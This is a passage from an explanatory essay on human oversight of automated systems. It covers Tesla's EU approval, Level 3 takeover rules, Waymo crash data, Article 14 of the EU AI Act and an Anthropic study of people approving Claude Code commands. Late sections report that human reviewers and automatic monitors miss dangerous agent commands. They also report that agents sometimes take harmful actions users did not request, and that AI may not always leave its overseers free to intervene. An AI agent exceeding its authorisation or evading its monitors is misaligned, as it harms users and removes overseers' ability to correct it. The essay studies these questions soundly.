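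The Dutch case therefore rests on equivalent safety, not on compliance with every clause. In November 2025 Tesla went further, arguing that some clauses were outdated and that changing the software to obey them would make it unsafe and unusable in many situations. The argument has some merit, since a rule written for simple lane keeping may be a poor fit for a system that drives through towns. But showing equivalent safety requires evidence about the driver and the software together, and Tesla's comparisons of crash rates don't provide it.

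Speed has been one point of dispute. On 1 December, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, published a *Q&A* (2026) about the approval, with a picture of the system exceeding the speed limit. Tesla had by then reduced how far the car could exceed the limit. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the RDW approved this change in early November at Tesla's request.

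ETSC's concern about speeding is also relevant to supervision. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the old margin allowed 75 km/h and the new one allows 55 km/h. With two seconds to react and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver needs about 73 metres to stop from 75 km/h and 47 metres from 55 km/h.

Tesla made other concessions in the autumn. It renamed Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving, made attention warnings come earlier and required drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The new name may matter as much as the sensors, because drivers in Victor's study crashed when they expected too much of the car. Jakobi reports that the European Commission still considered technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns before EU-wide approval.

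Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the draft agenda for that day's meeting of member states lists the request to approve the system "with possible vote". The committee had discussed it twice before without voting. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. The 12 states that already accept the system have about 28.7% of that population.

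Germany's transport minister supports fast approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Germany would bring the total to about 47%, so Tesla would still need at least two more countries, including some large ones. Elon Musk hopes for approval in December (Matta, *Tesla FSD*). If the states reject the request, the existing national approvals expire after six months.

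### Whether better monitoring is enough

The case for better monitoring is strong in crashes where the driver wasn't looking. A camera system that detected inattention within a few seconds, and slowed the car if the driver ignored the warnings, might well have saved the drivers in Williston and Mountain View.

Faster warnings produce more false alarms, however. Drivers in two of Victor's experiments looked away from the road about 600 times an hour on average, usually very briefly. If a monitor wrongly treated 1% of these glances as dangerous, it would give six false warnings an hour. If it also caught one glance an hour that really was dangerous, six of its seven warnings would be false, and the driver would have good reason to stop taking them seriously. Designers can reduce false warnings by making the monitor wait longer before each one, but this leaves the driver less time to react.

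Monitoring also reduces drivers' privacy. According to *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026), the EU's distraction rule puts a camera on the driver's face for the whole journey. Under EU law, the warning system may keep only the recordings it needs to work, may not pass them to third parties, and must delete the data immediately after processing. These limits seem reasonable for a device that buyers of new cars cannot refuse. But they also mean that the system will not preserve the kind of evidence that showed investigators where Uber's operator was looking.

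Even a perfect gaze tracker would measure only where the eyes point. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) tested whether people take in what they look at. They tracked drivers' eyes in a simulator and then gave them a surprise quiz on the billboards they had passed, a check that a car can't run on its driver in traffic.

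Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supervisor misses 20 of every 100 dangerous errors, ten because they are looking elsewhere and ten because they expect the car to cope. Perfect gaze monitoring would prevent the first ten misses, halving the total. But if the carmaker then relied on the camera to justify software that drivers trusted more, the misses caused by trust might rise from ten to 15 or 20, cancelling half or all of the gain.

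Victor and colleagues concluded that a car should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead. Monitoring could also support the second option by leaving the person to drive and using the eye tracker to determine when the computer should step in. ARGO's "supervised driving" mode divided the work similarly, but without a camera on the driver. If the eye tracker missed a distraction, the driver would be no worse off than in an ordinary car, unless they had come to rely on the backup. A false alarm could be more serious, because the car might brake or steer against an attentive driver.

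## Requests to take over, remote helpers and cars without controls

Better monitoring is meant to make the driver a more reliable supervisor, but some companies have changed the person's job instead. A Level 3 car lets the driver look away until it requests a takeover. Robotaxis get help from staff in a distant office, and the newest ones have no steering wheel or pedals.

### From request to standstill

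*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs lists a later supplement that regulators have adopted.

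While the system is on, it must manage every situation, including its own failures, but the driver has to stay available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must request a takeover. It must also look for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it finds fewer than two such signs in 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the driver does not react suitably within 15 seconds, it requests a takeover.

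The request then follows a fixed sequence.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and adds a vibration or a jolt |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimal risk manoeuvre with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared |
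| At standstill | Switches the system off until someone restarts the car |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in the first 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking. If the car knows in advance that it can't continue, for example because its exit is coming up, it must request the takeover early enough to stop before that point, which at this speed means at least 524 metres ahead. If an unforeseen problem arises, such as missing lane markings, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

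If the driver falls asleep, 55 seconds or more can pass before the car begins to stop, and at 130 km/h it covers about two kilometres in that time. A Level 3 car does keep steering and braking until it has stopped, though, unlike a car with only the lane keeping that UN Regulation 79 allows.

The regulation requires the car to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, so that avoiding sudden obstacles does not depend on the driver. A takeover request is meant for situations where the car can still drive safely for about another 10 seconds.

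The override is also weaker than in driver assistance. Turning the wheel takes control only if the driver exceeds a set force for a set time, and the threshold depends partly on whether the driver is looking at the road. The rules allow the car to reduce or ignore a steering or pedal input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision, and to wait until an emergency manoeuvre is over before letting the driver switch the system off. The designers of VaMP and ARGO, by contrast, gave the person the final say in every situation.

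### How long drivers take to respond

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, tested how much warning an inattentive driver needs. Thirty-two BMW employees rode at 120 km/h in a moving simulator while doing a visual task on a tablet. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal an accident blocking the lane, and the car requested a takeover. Some drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and others had seven.

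Drivers given five seconds' warning braked after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven braked after 3.1, so the second group used up about half of the extra time before braking. Both groups also handled the car more roughly than 13 colleagues who had driven the same road manually. Their average peak acceleration, which combines braking and cornering, was 6.8 metres per second squared with five seconds' warning and 5.7 with seven, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 for the manual drivers. Most of those who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot. Seven seconds was enough for most people to avoid the wreck when the middle lane was empty, but they still drove worse than people who had been watching the road all along.

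Most requests should be less urgent than this. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to take control on a simulated motorway when nothing was wrong, while they were either watching the system or reading a newspaper. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those who were reading were slower. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

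The slowest drivers may have been able to act sooner. The researchers had told them to take control only when they felt it was safe, and drivers in the automated-highway experiments of the 1990s also took their time when they had a minute to respond. The stronger warning that UN Regulation 157 requires after four seconds might have hurried the slowest drivers. Still, Eriksson and Stanton's main advice is sound, because a designer who plans for the average driver will leave slower ones too little time, and a needlessly short deadline may make people swerve or brake harshly when there is no danger.

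Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, repeated the test on English motorways with 12 people in a Tesla. The median time was 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.6 in the simulator, and the longest was 15.4. These drivers had extra training, were responsible for watching the road and had a safety driver beside them, so their times may not apply to someone watching a film.

The largest summary comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, who combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 average times from different experimental conditions, the overall mean was 2.7 seconds, and the individual averages ranged from 0.7 to 19.8. Comparisons within the same study show what made a difference:

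| Change in the situation | Effect on the average time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.4 seconds longer |
| Holding a phone or tablet | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.2 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.0 second shorter |
| Sound added to a purely visual request | 1.4 seconds shorter |

The results for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each. The effect of holding a device is better supported, but UN Regulation 157 doesn't fully address it. The car has to switch off entertainment on its own screens, but it can't stop the driver from holding a phone.

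The regulation's 10 seconds is well above the average of 2.7 seconds. But Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the analysis used averages, so some people took much longer, and that collisions come from such exceptional cases. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The analysis also measured how soon people took over, not how well they then drove.

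### Taking the wheel and driving well

A driver can take the wheel in two seconds and still know little about what the surrounding traffic is doing. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied drivers taking back control in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation handed over either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both cases, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane, during which they covered more than a kilometre at 70 mph.

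After the first 10 seconds or so, drivers who could predict the handover steered more steadily than those who had looked away. This suggests that a car should not treat the first touch of the wheel as proof that the driver is ready, although unsteady steering is not necessarily dangerous, and these drivers had no time to prepare because the automation switched off without first requesting a takeover. UN Regulation 157 partly addresses the question of readiness. If a driver simply takes hold of the wheel during a takeover request, automatic control ends only if the car also confirms that the driver is paying attention, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This check takes a moment and can't establish whether the driver has noticed a particular hazard, such as a motorcycle in the next lane.

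Drivers may also interrupt a minimal risk manoeuvre that was going well. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, ran four studies of this phase and found that drivers intervened mainly because they preferred a different manoeuvre from the one the car had chosen. A driver who looks up to find the car braking in its lane may steer round the problem and into the path of another vehicle. Karakaya also found that, under some conditions, the risk of a collision fell when the car helped the driver decide what to do, taking account of traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

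### Experts who kept watching

Some people may prefer to keep watching the road even in a Level 3 car. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (2025), studied eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams. Each sat in the back of a Renault behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a hidden driver in front imitated an automated system. The assessors kept checking their mirrors and the neighbouring lanes. They answered requests to take over and took control another 43 times without being asked, often to prevent a conflict with other traffic or to keep traffic flowing.

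The researchers conclude that safe use of such a system requires active monitoring, which makes the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 less clear. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the assessors' main task was to monitor the system and they had to describe their thoughts aloud. They also received a request about every seven minutes, which is more than enough to keep most people alert. The study does show how skilled drivers handle the job when they choose to watch. If safety depended on everyone doing the same, the car would be a Level 2 car, even if its instructions were less strict.

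An experiment at Leeds suggests that ordinary drivers tend to wait for an alarm before they step in. Merat and Jamson, in *How do drivers behave in a highly automated car?*, told 39 people to keep monitoring an automated car, which sounded an alarm when it could not cope. When the vehicle ahead braked hard, drivers braked 1.9 seconds after its brake lights came on, compared with 0.4 seconds when they were driving themselves. In the event that was hardest to anticipate, 37 of the 39 braked only after the alarm. They may have lost track of the traffic, or trusted the alarm and waited for it. Either way, people who expect a request to take over tend to rely on it, so the car has to detect nearly every situation that needs one.

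### Why few people can buy a Level 3 car

Few manufacturers have sold or leased such a car. Honda leased a small number in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later in parts of the United States. BMW followed in Germany in 2024. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026), describes automated lane keeping as one of the first commercially available systems to let a driver safely hand over control.

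In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, which the German newspaper Handelsblatt attributed to weak demand and high costs. Mercedes shifted its focus to a Level 2 system that also works in towns but requires the driver to keep watching.

A Level 3 car needs extra sensors and backup steering and brakes to drive safely without supervision, yet its driver can look away only on some motorways in suitable conditions. A Level 2 system is cheaper to build, and it can operate on far more roads because its maker can leave the difficult cases to the driver.

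### Advice from a distance and remote driving

Robotaxis can run with no driver on board, but the companies behind them still employ people who can help the cars remotely in two ways. In remote assistance, the car remains in control and a person answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a route around an obstacle. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a radio link.

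Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice, because a car that has only asked for advice can wait in a safe place until the answer comes. If the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive and the command takes another quarter to return, a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres during the delay alone. Adding the two-second reaction time used throughout these examples, it travels about 35 metres before it responds. At walking pace it travels only three or four metres in the same time, so remote driving is best suited to moving a stuck car slowly.

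A lost connection also affects remote driving and remote assistance differently. A remotely driven car must stop at once or let its own software take over, much like the desert robots that lost their radio signal. A remotely assisted car can carry on if it can resolve the problem itself. Otherwise it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, though it might still block a junction for a long time.

Waymo, whose predecessor at Google gave up on handing control back to customers, relies mainly on advice from remote staff. In February 2026 it told a US senator that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars, too few to supervise by watching each car for mistakes. The staff instead respond to requests for help from the cars.

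Such a ratio works while the requests are spread out. Suppose 1,000 cars each need a minute of help every two hours. On average, about eight helpers are busy, so a team of 20 is enough. If a power cut causes 500 of the cars to request help at the same moment, the team needs 25 minutes to clear the requests. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first. Waymo said that the surge of requests caused a backlog, and that stationary cars added to the congestion.

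Remote helpers can also give wrong advice. According to the NTSB's preliminary account of an incident in Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car sent a remote helper a query about whether a school bus ahead had its signals on. The helper wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

With other errors, the car never requests help. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through roadworks at speed. A remote helper can't prevent that unless the car first recognises that something is unusual. Remote assistance shares this weakness with takeover requests, but it has the great advantage that the car doesn't need an answer within seconds to stay safe.

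### Tesla's monitors

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each Model Y. Much like a DARPA official with a stop switch, this monitor could tell the car to stop but could not easily steer it or reach the brake pedal. The monitor could help passengers, report errors and stop the car if it was about to enter a junction wrongly, but would have been much less useful in a fast-developing emergency than a safety driver behind the wheel.

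In January 2026 Tesla began carrying some passengers without a monitor. Its remote staff can drive a stuck car at low speed as a last resort, but a monitor is the one person who might notice a mistake that the car does not report. A petition to NHTSA, the US regulator, describes a possible example. According to the agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. It had no reports of crashes or injuries, and the allegation remains unproven.

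### Taking out the brake pedal

American car standards require brakes that a person can operate by hand or foot. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop this requirement for vehicles that no human is meant to drive. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes the start of a rulemaking, although its headline suggests the change is settled. Under the proposal, cars without pedals would have to stop within the same distances as other cars, and automated cars that keep manual controls would still have to meet all the existing rules.

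The braking test would show that a car can stop when its software commands it, but not that the software gives the command when a child steps into the road. NHTSA is working on separate standards for how automated cars behave, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to complete them before President Trump's term ends. Until then, the agency can investigate unsafe behaviour and order recalls, usually after something has gone wrong. Morrison also wants to change rules on mirrors and indirect references to the steering wheel, although no federal standard requires a car to have one.

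On 3 September 2026, before these changes were complete, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In the United States a manufacturer certifies its own cars, and Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab met every applicable standard. The agency opened an audit that same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit will examine the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab. The audit concerns the legal and technical basis for certification, not how well the car drives, and opening it does not mean that NHTSA has found the car unsafe.

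Removing the controls reduces safety only slightly if the only people on board are passengers. They may be asleep, drunk or unable to drive, and none of them has agreed to supervise. A pedal within their reach could even cause a crash. The lack of controls matters more once the car has stopped. A police officer or firefighter can get into a robotaxi with a steering wheel and move it out of the way, at least if the company has unlocked the controls. With a Cybercab, they need the software or remote staff to move it. NHTSA had already called on robotaxi companies in July to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews.

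### Crash rates with nobody at the wheel

Waymo has the most useful published record of driving without anyone at the wheel. Kusano and colleagues at the company covered all its driverless miles up to the end of January 2025 in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They took the crashes from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA and the mileage from the company. For comparison, they estimated how often human drivers crash in the same kinds of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same cities.

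Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving an injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury than human drivers did. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less frequent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

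This comparison avoids the main problems with Tesla's figures for Autopilot, because it matches the types of road and the locations, and Waymo's cars can't hand their hardest miles to a human driver. However, Waymo employees wrote the study, and the human crash rate is partly estimated because people often don't report minor crashes. That is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since airbag crashes, which are harder to hide, fell by 91% at junctions. A separate study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. It counts only claims against the car's own side, so it measures fault better than it measures the total harm in crashes involving the cars.

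The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That makes it a fair way to judge whether robotaxis make streets safer than they are now, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a tougher standard.

The mileage is also too small to compare deaths. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, one would expect only 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of a lower rate. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

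The record is strong evidence that cars can drive without a supervisor on board on the city streets where Waymo operated. Nobody in the car catches the software's errors, so dangerous errors must already be rarer than human drivers' crashes there. The study does not compare Waymo's cars with and without a safety driver, so a good safety driver might still have prevented some of the remaining crashes. The results also include the effect of any help from remote staff.

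Waymo's safety results don't carry over to other roads or other companies' cars. The human benchmark was for ordinary streets, and new environments can bring new errors, as when a problem with roadworks later made Waymo suspend its motorway service. Tesla's robotaxis use different sensors and software, so their safety has to be measured separately. If 1,000 of them each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about ten weeks. That should be enough for a first comparison of injury crashes, because human drivers would have roughly 30 in that distance. The same fleet would need more than four and a half years to reach 250 million miles.

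## Human oversight of other AI systems and the comparison with driving

Waymo has removed the human supervisor from its cars, but EU law will soon require human oversight of many other AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of this rule in the AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it needs much the same abilities as someone carrying out the five steps of a rescue in a car. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse any output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar control that halts it "in a safe state".

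The article also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, which is closely related to complacency. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine what this means legally and describe an uneven division of responsibility between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Awareness may be a weak remedy. In the Volvo experiments, 16 of the 60 drivers who had taken a class on the car's limits still hit the obstacle.

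Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake, so the real figure is probably between one in a hundred and one in ten.

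Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new dates in the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Cars are outside this timetable because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

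### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules rest on an untested assumption. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its decisions, and if the official misses an error, the agency and the software's vendor can blame the official. Green compares this with how people assign blame after car crashes, a pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

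Human oversight can increase errors if it leads an agency to adopt a worse system. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong and an official catches 20 of the errors, leaving 80. That is better than the algorithm alone, but if the agency would otherwise have kept an older procedure with 50 errors, the promise of oversight has led to 30 more. Green's argument therefore requires both that overseers catch few errors and that their presence persuades agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have turned down. Experiments can test the first claim, but the second is about politics and much harder to measure.

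Working conditions are part of the problem with human oversight. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green gives the example of people who review Gmail account bans. They have many cases and little time, and they may not be good at judging them anyway. More time would help them handle the workload but wouldn't necessarily improve their judgement.

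Green wants institutions to take over much of the burden. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Koopman and Osyk make a similar demand of companies that test self-driving cars.

### What the person is there to do

Catching errors is only one possible reason for involving a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a "human in the loop" as someone involved in a particular decision by an algorithm, and distinguishes nine roles that person can have.

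| Role | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct errors and bias, or adapt the result to the situation |
| Resilience | Act as a backup when the system fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility for the outcome |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has dealt with a concern |
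| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people use the system |

A safety driver mainly has the first two roles. VaMP's driver also provided some friction by approving lane changes, and Tesla's robotaxi monitors were partly an interface for passengers. These roles can conflict. An official who must decide 200 cases a day adds little friction, and a person who is mainly there to take responsibility may have no power to correct anything.

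Crootof and her two colleagues, all lawyers, disagree about how much good AI will do, but they agree that lawmakers often add a person to an AI system carelessly. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that an algorithm lacks the judgement people have, and assume that putting the two together will combine their strengths. But the combination has problems of its own, such as badly timed handovers. Crootof and her colleagues therefore want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system, including its design and the organisation around it. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

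They also give examples of rules that have worked, for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. These are good evidence that human oversight is not always useless. An overseer with enough time, proper training, good information and the authority to say no can be effective, and Green also discusses changes that might improve oversight. The dispute is largely about whether those conditions can be required by law and verified.

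Compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act is difficult to check, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to do it. An inspector with a checklist can easily confirm that there is a stop button and a training manual. Finding out whether the overseer would press the button in time takes an experiment, and the result may change after a software update or under a heavier workload. The Vienna Convention avoided this difficulty for cars by requiring only that the driver be able to override the system.

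Another reply is that human oversight can make someone answerable for a decision, even if that person catches few errors. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* describes this hope, and points out that European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions without guidance on how to judge its quality. Someone refused a loan may reasonably want a named person to explain the refusal and hear an appeal, but that person needs the power to change the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures are outside the human's control and that the law should assign responsibility accordingly, to avoid "scapegoating". Accountability is therefore a good reason to involve a person, but it doesn't show that the person makes the system safe.

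### What approval rates can show

Some of the best recent measurements come from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

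A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. If 5 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 995, or 99.5%. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random without reading anything has a lower approval rate, 97%, but will probably let all five dangerous commands through.

Slipping in commands already known to be dangerous and counting how many the reviewer rejects would give better evidence. The count means little without the share of harmless commands the reviewer also rejects, since someone who rejects everything will catch every danger. It would also help to know how long the reviewer looked at each command and whether they could recognise the danger when they tried, because someone who reads a command carefully but doesn't understand it needs different help from someone who doesn't read it.

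Anthropic ran part of this test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

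That decline suggests a loss of attention, since people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like during one session. It would be weaker evidence if the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also working on an invented project with nothing of their own at risk, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. Even so, 13.6% is so low that they could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

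Anthropic also gave the commands to an automatic check, called auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The company sells this product, and its article does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

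The testers would also have added little to the automatic check. They caught six of the 116 commands that it missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%), so the testers and the software tended to miss the same commands. A second check adds less than its own success rate suggests if it fails in the same cases as the first, and here using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

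Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to requesting approval, much as a Level 3 car requests a takeover. By then, the user may have lost track of what the agent was doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the experiment if such reviews are rare enough to get proper attention.

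People seem to pay more attention when they are asked less often and about something more substantial. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since many may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Experience also changes how people supervise. Resilient Cyber reports a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users turned on fully automatic approval in 20% of sessions and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* takes this as a sign that people learn when to step in. The difference may also arise because an agent that runs longer between approvals gives its user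 more to interrupt. Like California's disengagement reports, the study doesn't count the errors that people missed.

### How far the comparison with driving holds

A summary of *Humans in the Loop* on Andrew Clark's website illustrates the MABA-MABA trap with a person who has to take over from an automated car moments before a crash and is therefore set up to fail and be blamed. This example fits some AI systems much better than others.

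Few overseers of other AI systems have only two seconds to react. An agent that requests permission waits for the answer, as VaMP did before a lane change, so the user can study a command for as long as they like. The difficulty is the number of commands, since reading 200 of them for 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes. An official with a queue of cases has the same problem. If the user lets the agent run without approval, however, it can delete a folder faster than anyone can read the command, and the overseer may have even less time than a driver.

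A driver can also see the road without relying on the car's cameras. Many overseers see only what the system shows them, perhaps a score and a short explanation, and need other records to tell whether it is wrong. Some errors never become visible. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, the bank never sees the repayments that would have shown its mistake. The overseer's job is harder than the driver's in this respect. But making an error visible is not enough, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though it was in front of them.

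Mistakes by other AI systems are usually easier to reverse than those of a self-driving car. Nobody can undo a fatal crash, but a programmer can restore an overwritten file, and an official can correct a wrongly refused benefit, though the claimant may already have spent months without money. When errors are reversible, an organisation can check a sample of decisions afterwards instead of having to catch every error as it happens. Later checks are not enough for an agent that could publish a company's private source code. A sensible design would therefore save the overseer's attention for actions that can't be reversed.

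Most drivers can do what a driver-assistance system does, and can recognise a car leaving its lane without special training. Someone overseeing another kind of AI system may have to judge code or an interpretation of a medical scan that they could not have produced. Bainbridge's warning about supervising a machine that makes better decisions than its supervisor applies here. The overseer can still notice that a result is absurd or that the system is working on the wrong problem, but that is a much smaller job than Article 14 seems to describe.

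Stopping an AI system is often safer than stopping a car on a motorway, where two Tesla drivers died in stationary cars. A hiring program can pause for a week with little harm. But if a hospital switches off software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it needs another way to find those patients. An agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave the data unusable. The term "safe state" in Article 14 covers this problem, and for some systems the provider will have to design something like a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that the system finishes or undoes its current step before stopping.

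Human oversight is also easier to test in other AI systems than in cars. A software company can insert fake dangerous commands into ordinary work, at no risk, to measure whether people are checking. Carmakers have to rely on driver monitoring because they can't put a fake pedestrian in front of their customers.

A car doesn't try to stop its supervisor from intervening, but nobody can assume the same of every AI agent. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

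### The British call for human control

The institute wrote this in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, which the government published on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee that day, including a warning that AI might "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The institute said it was highly uncertain about this.

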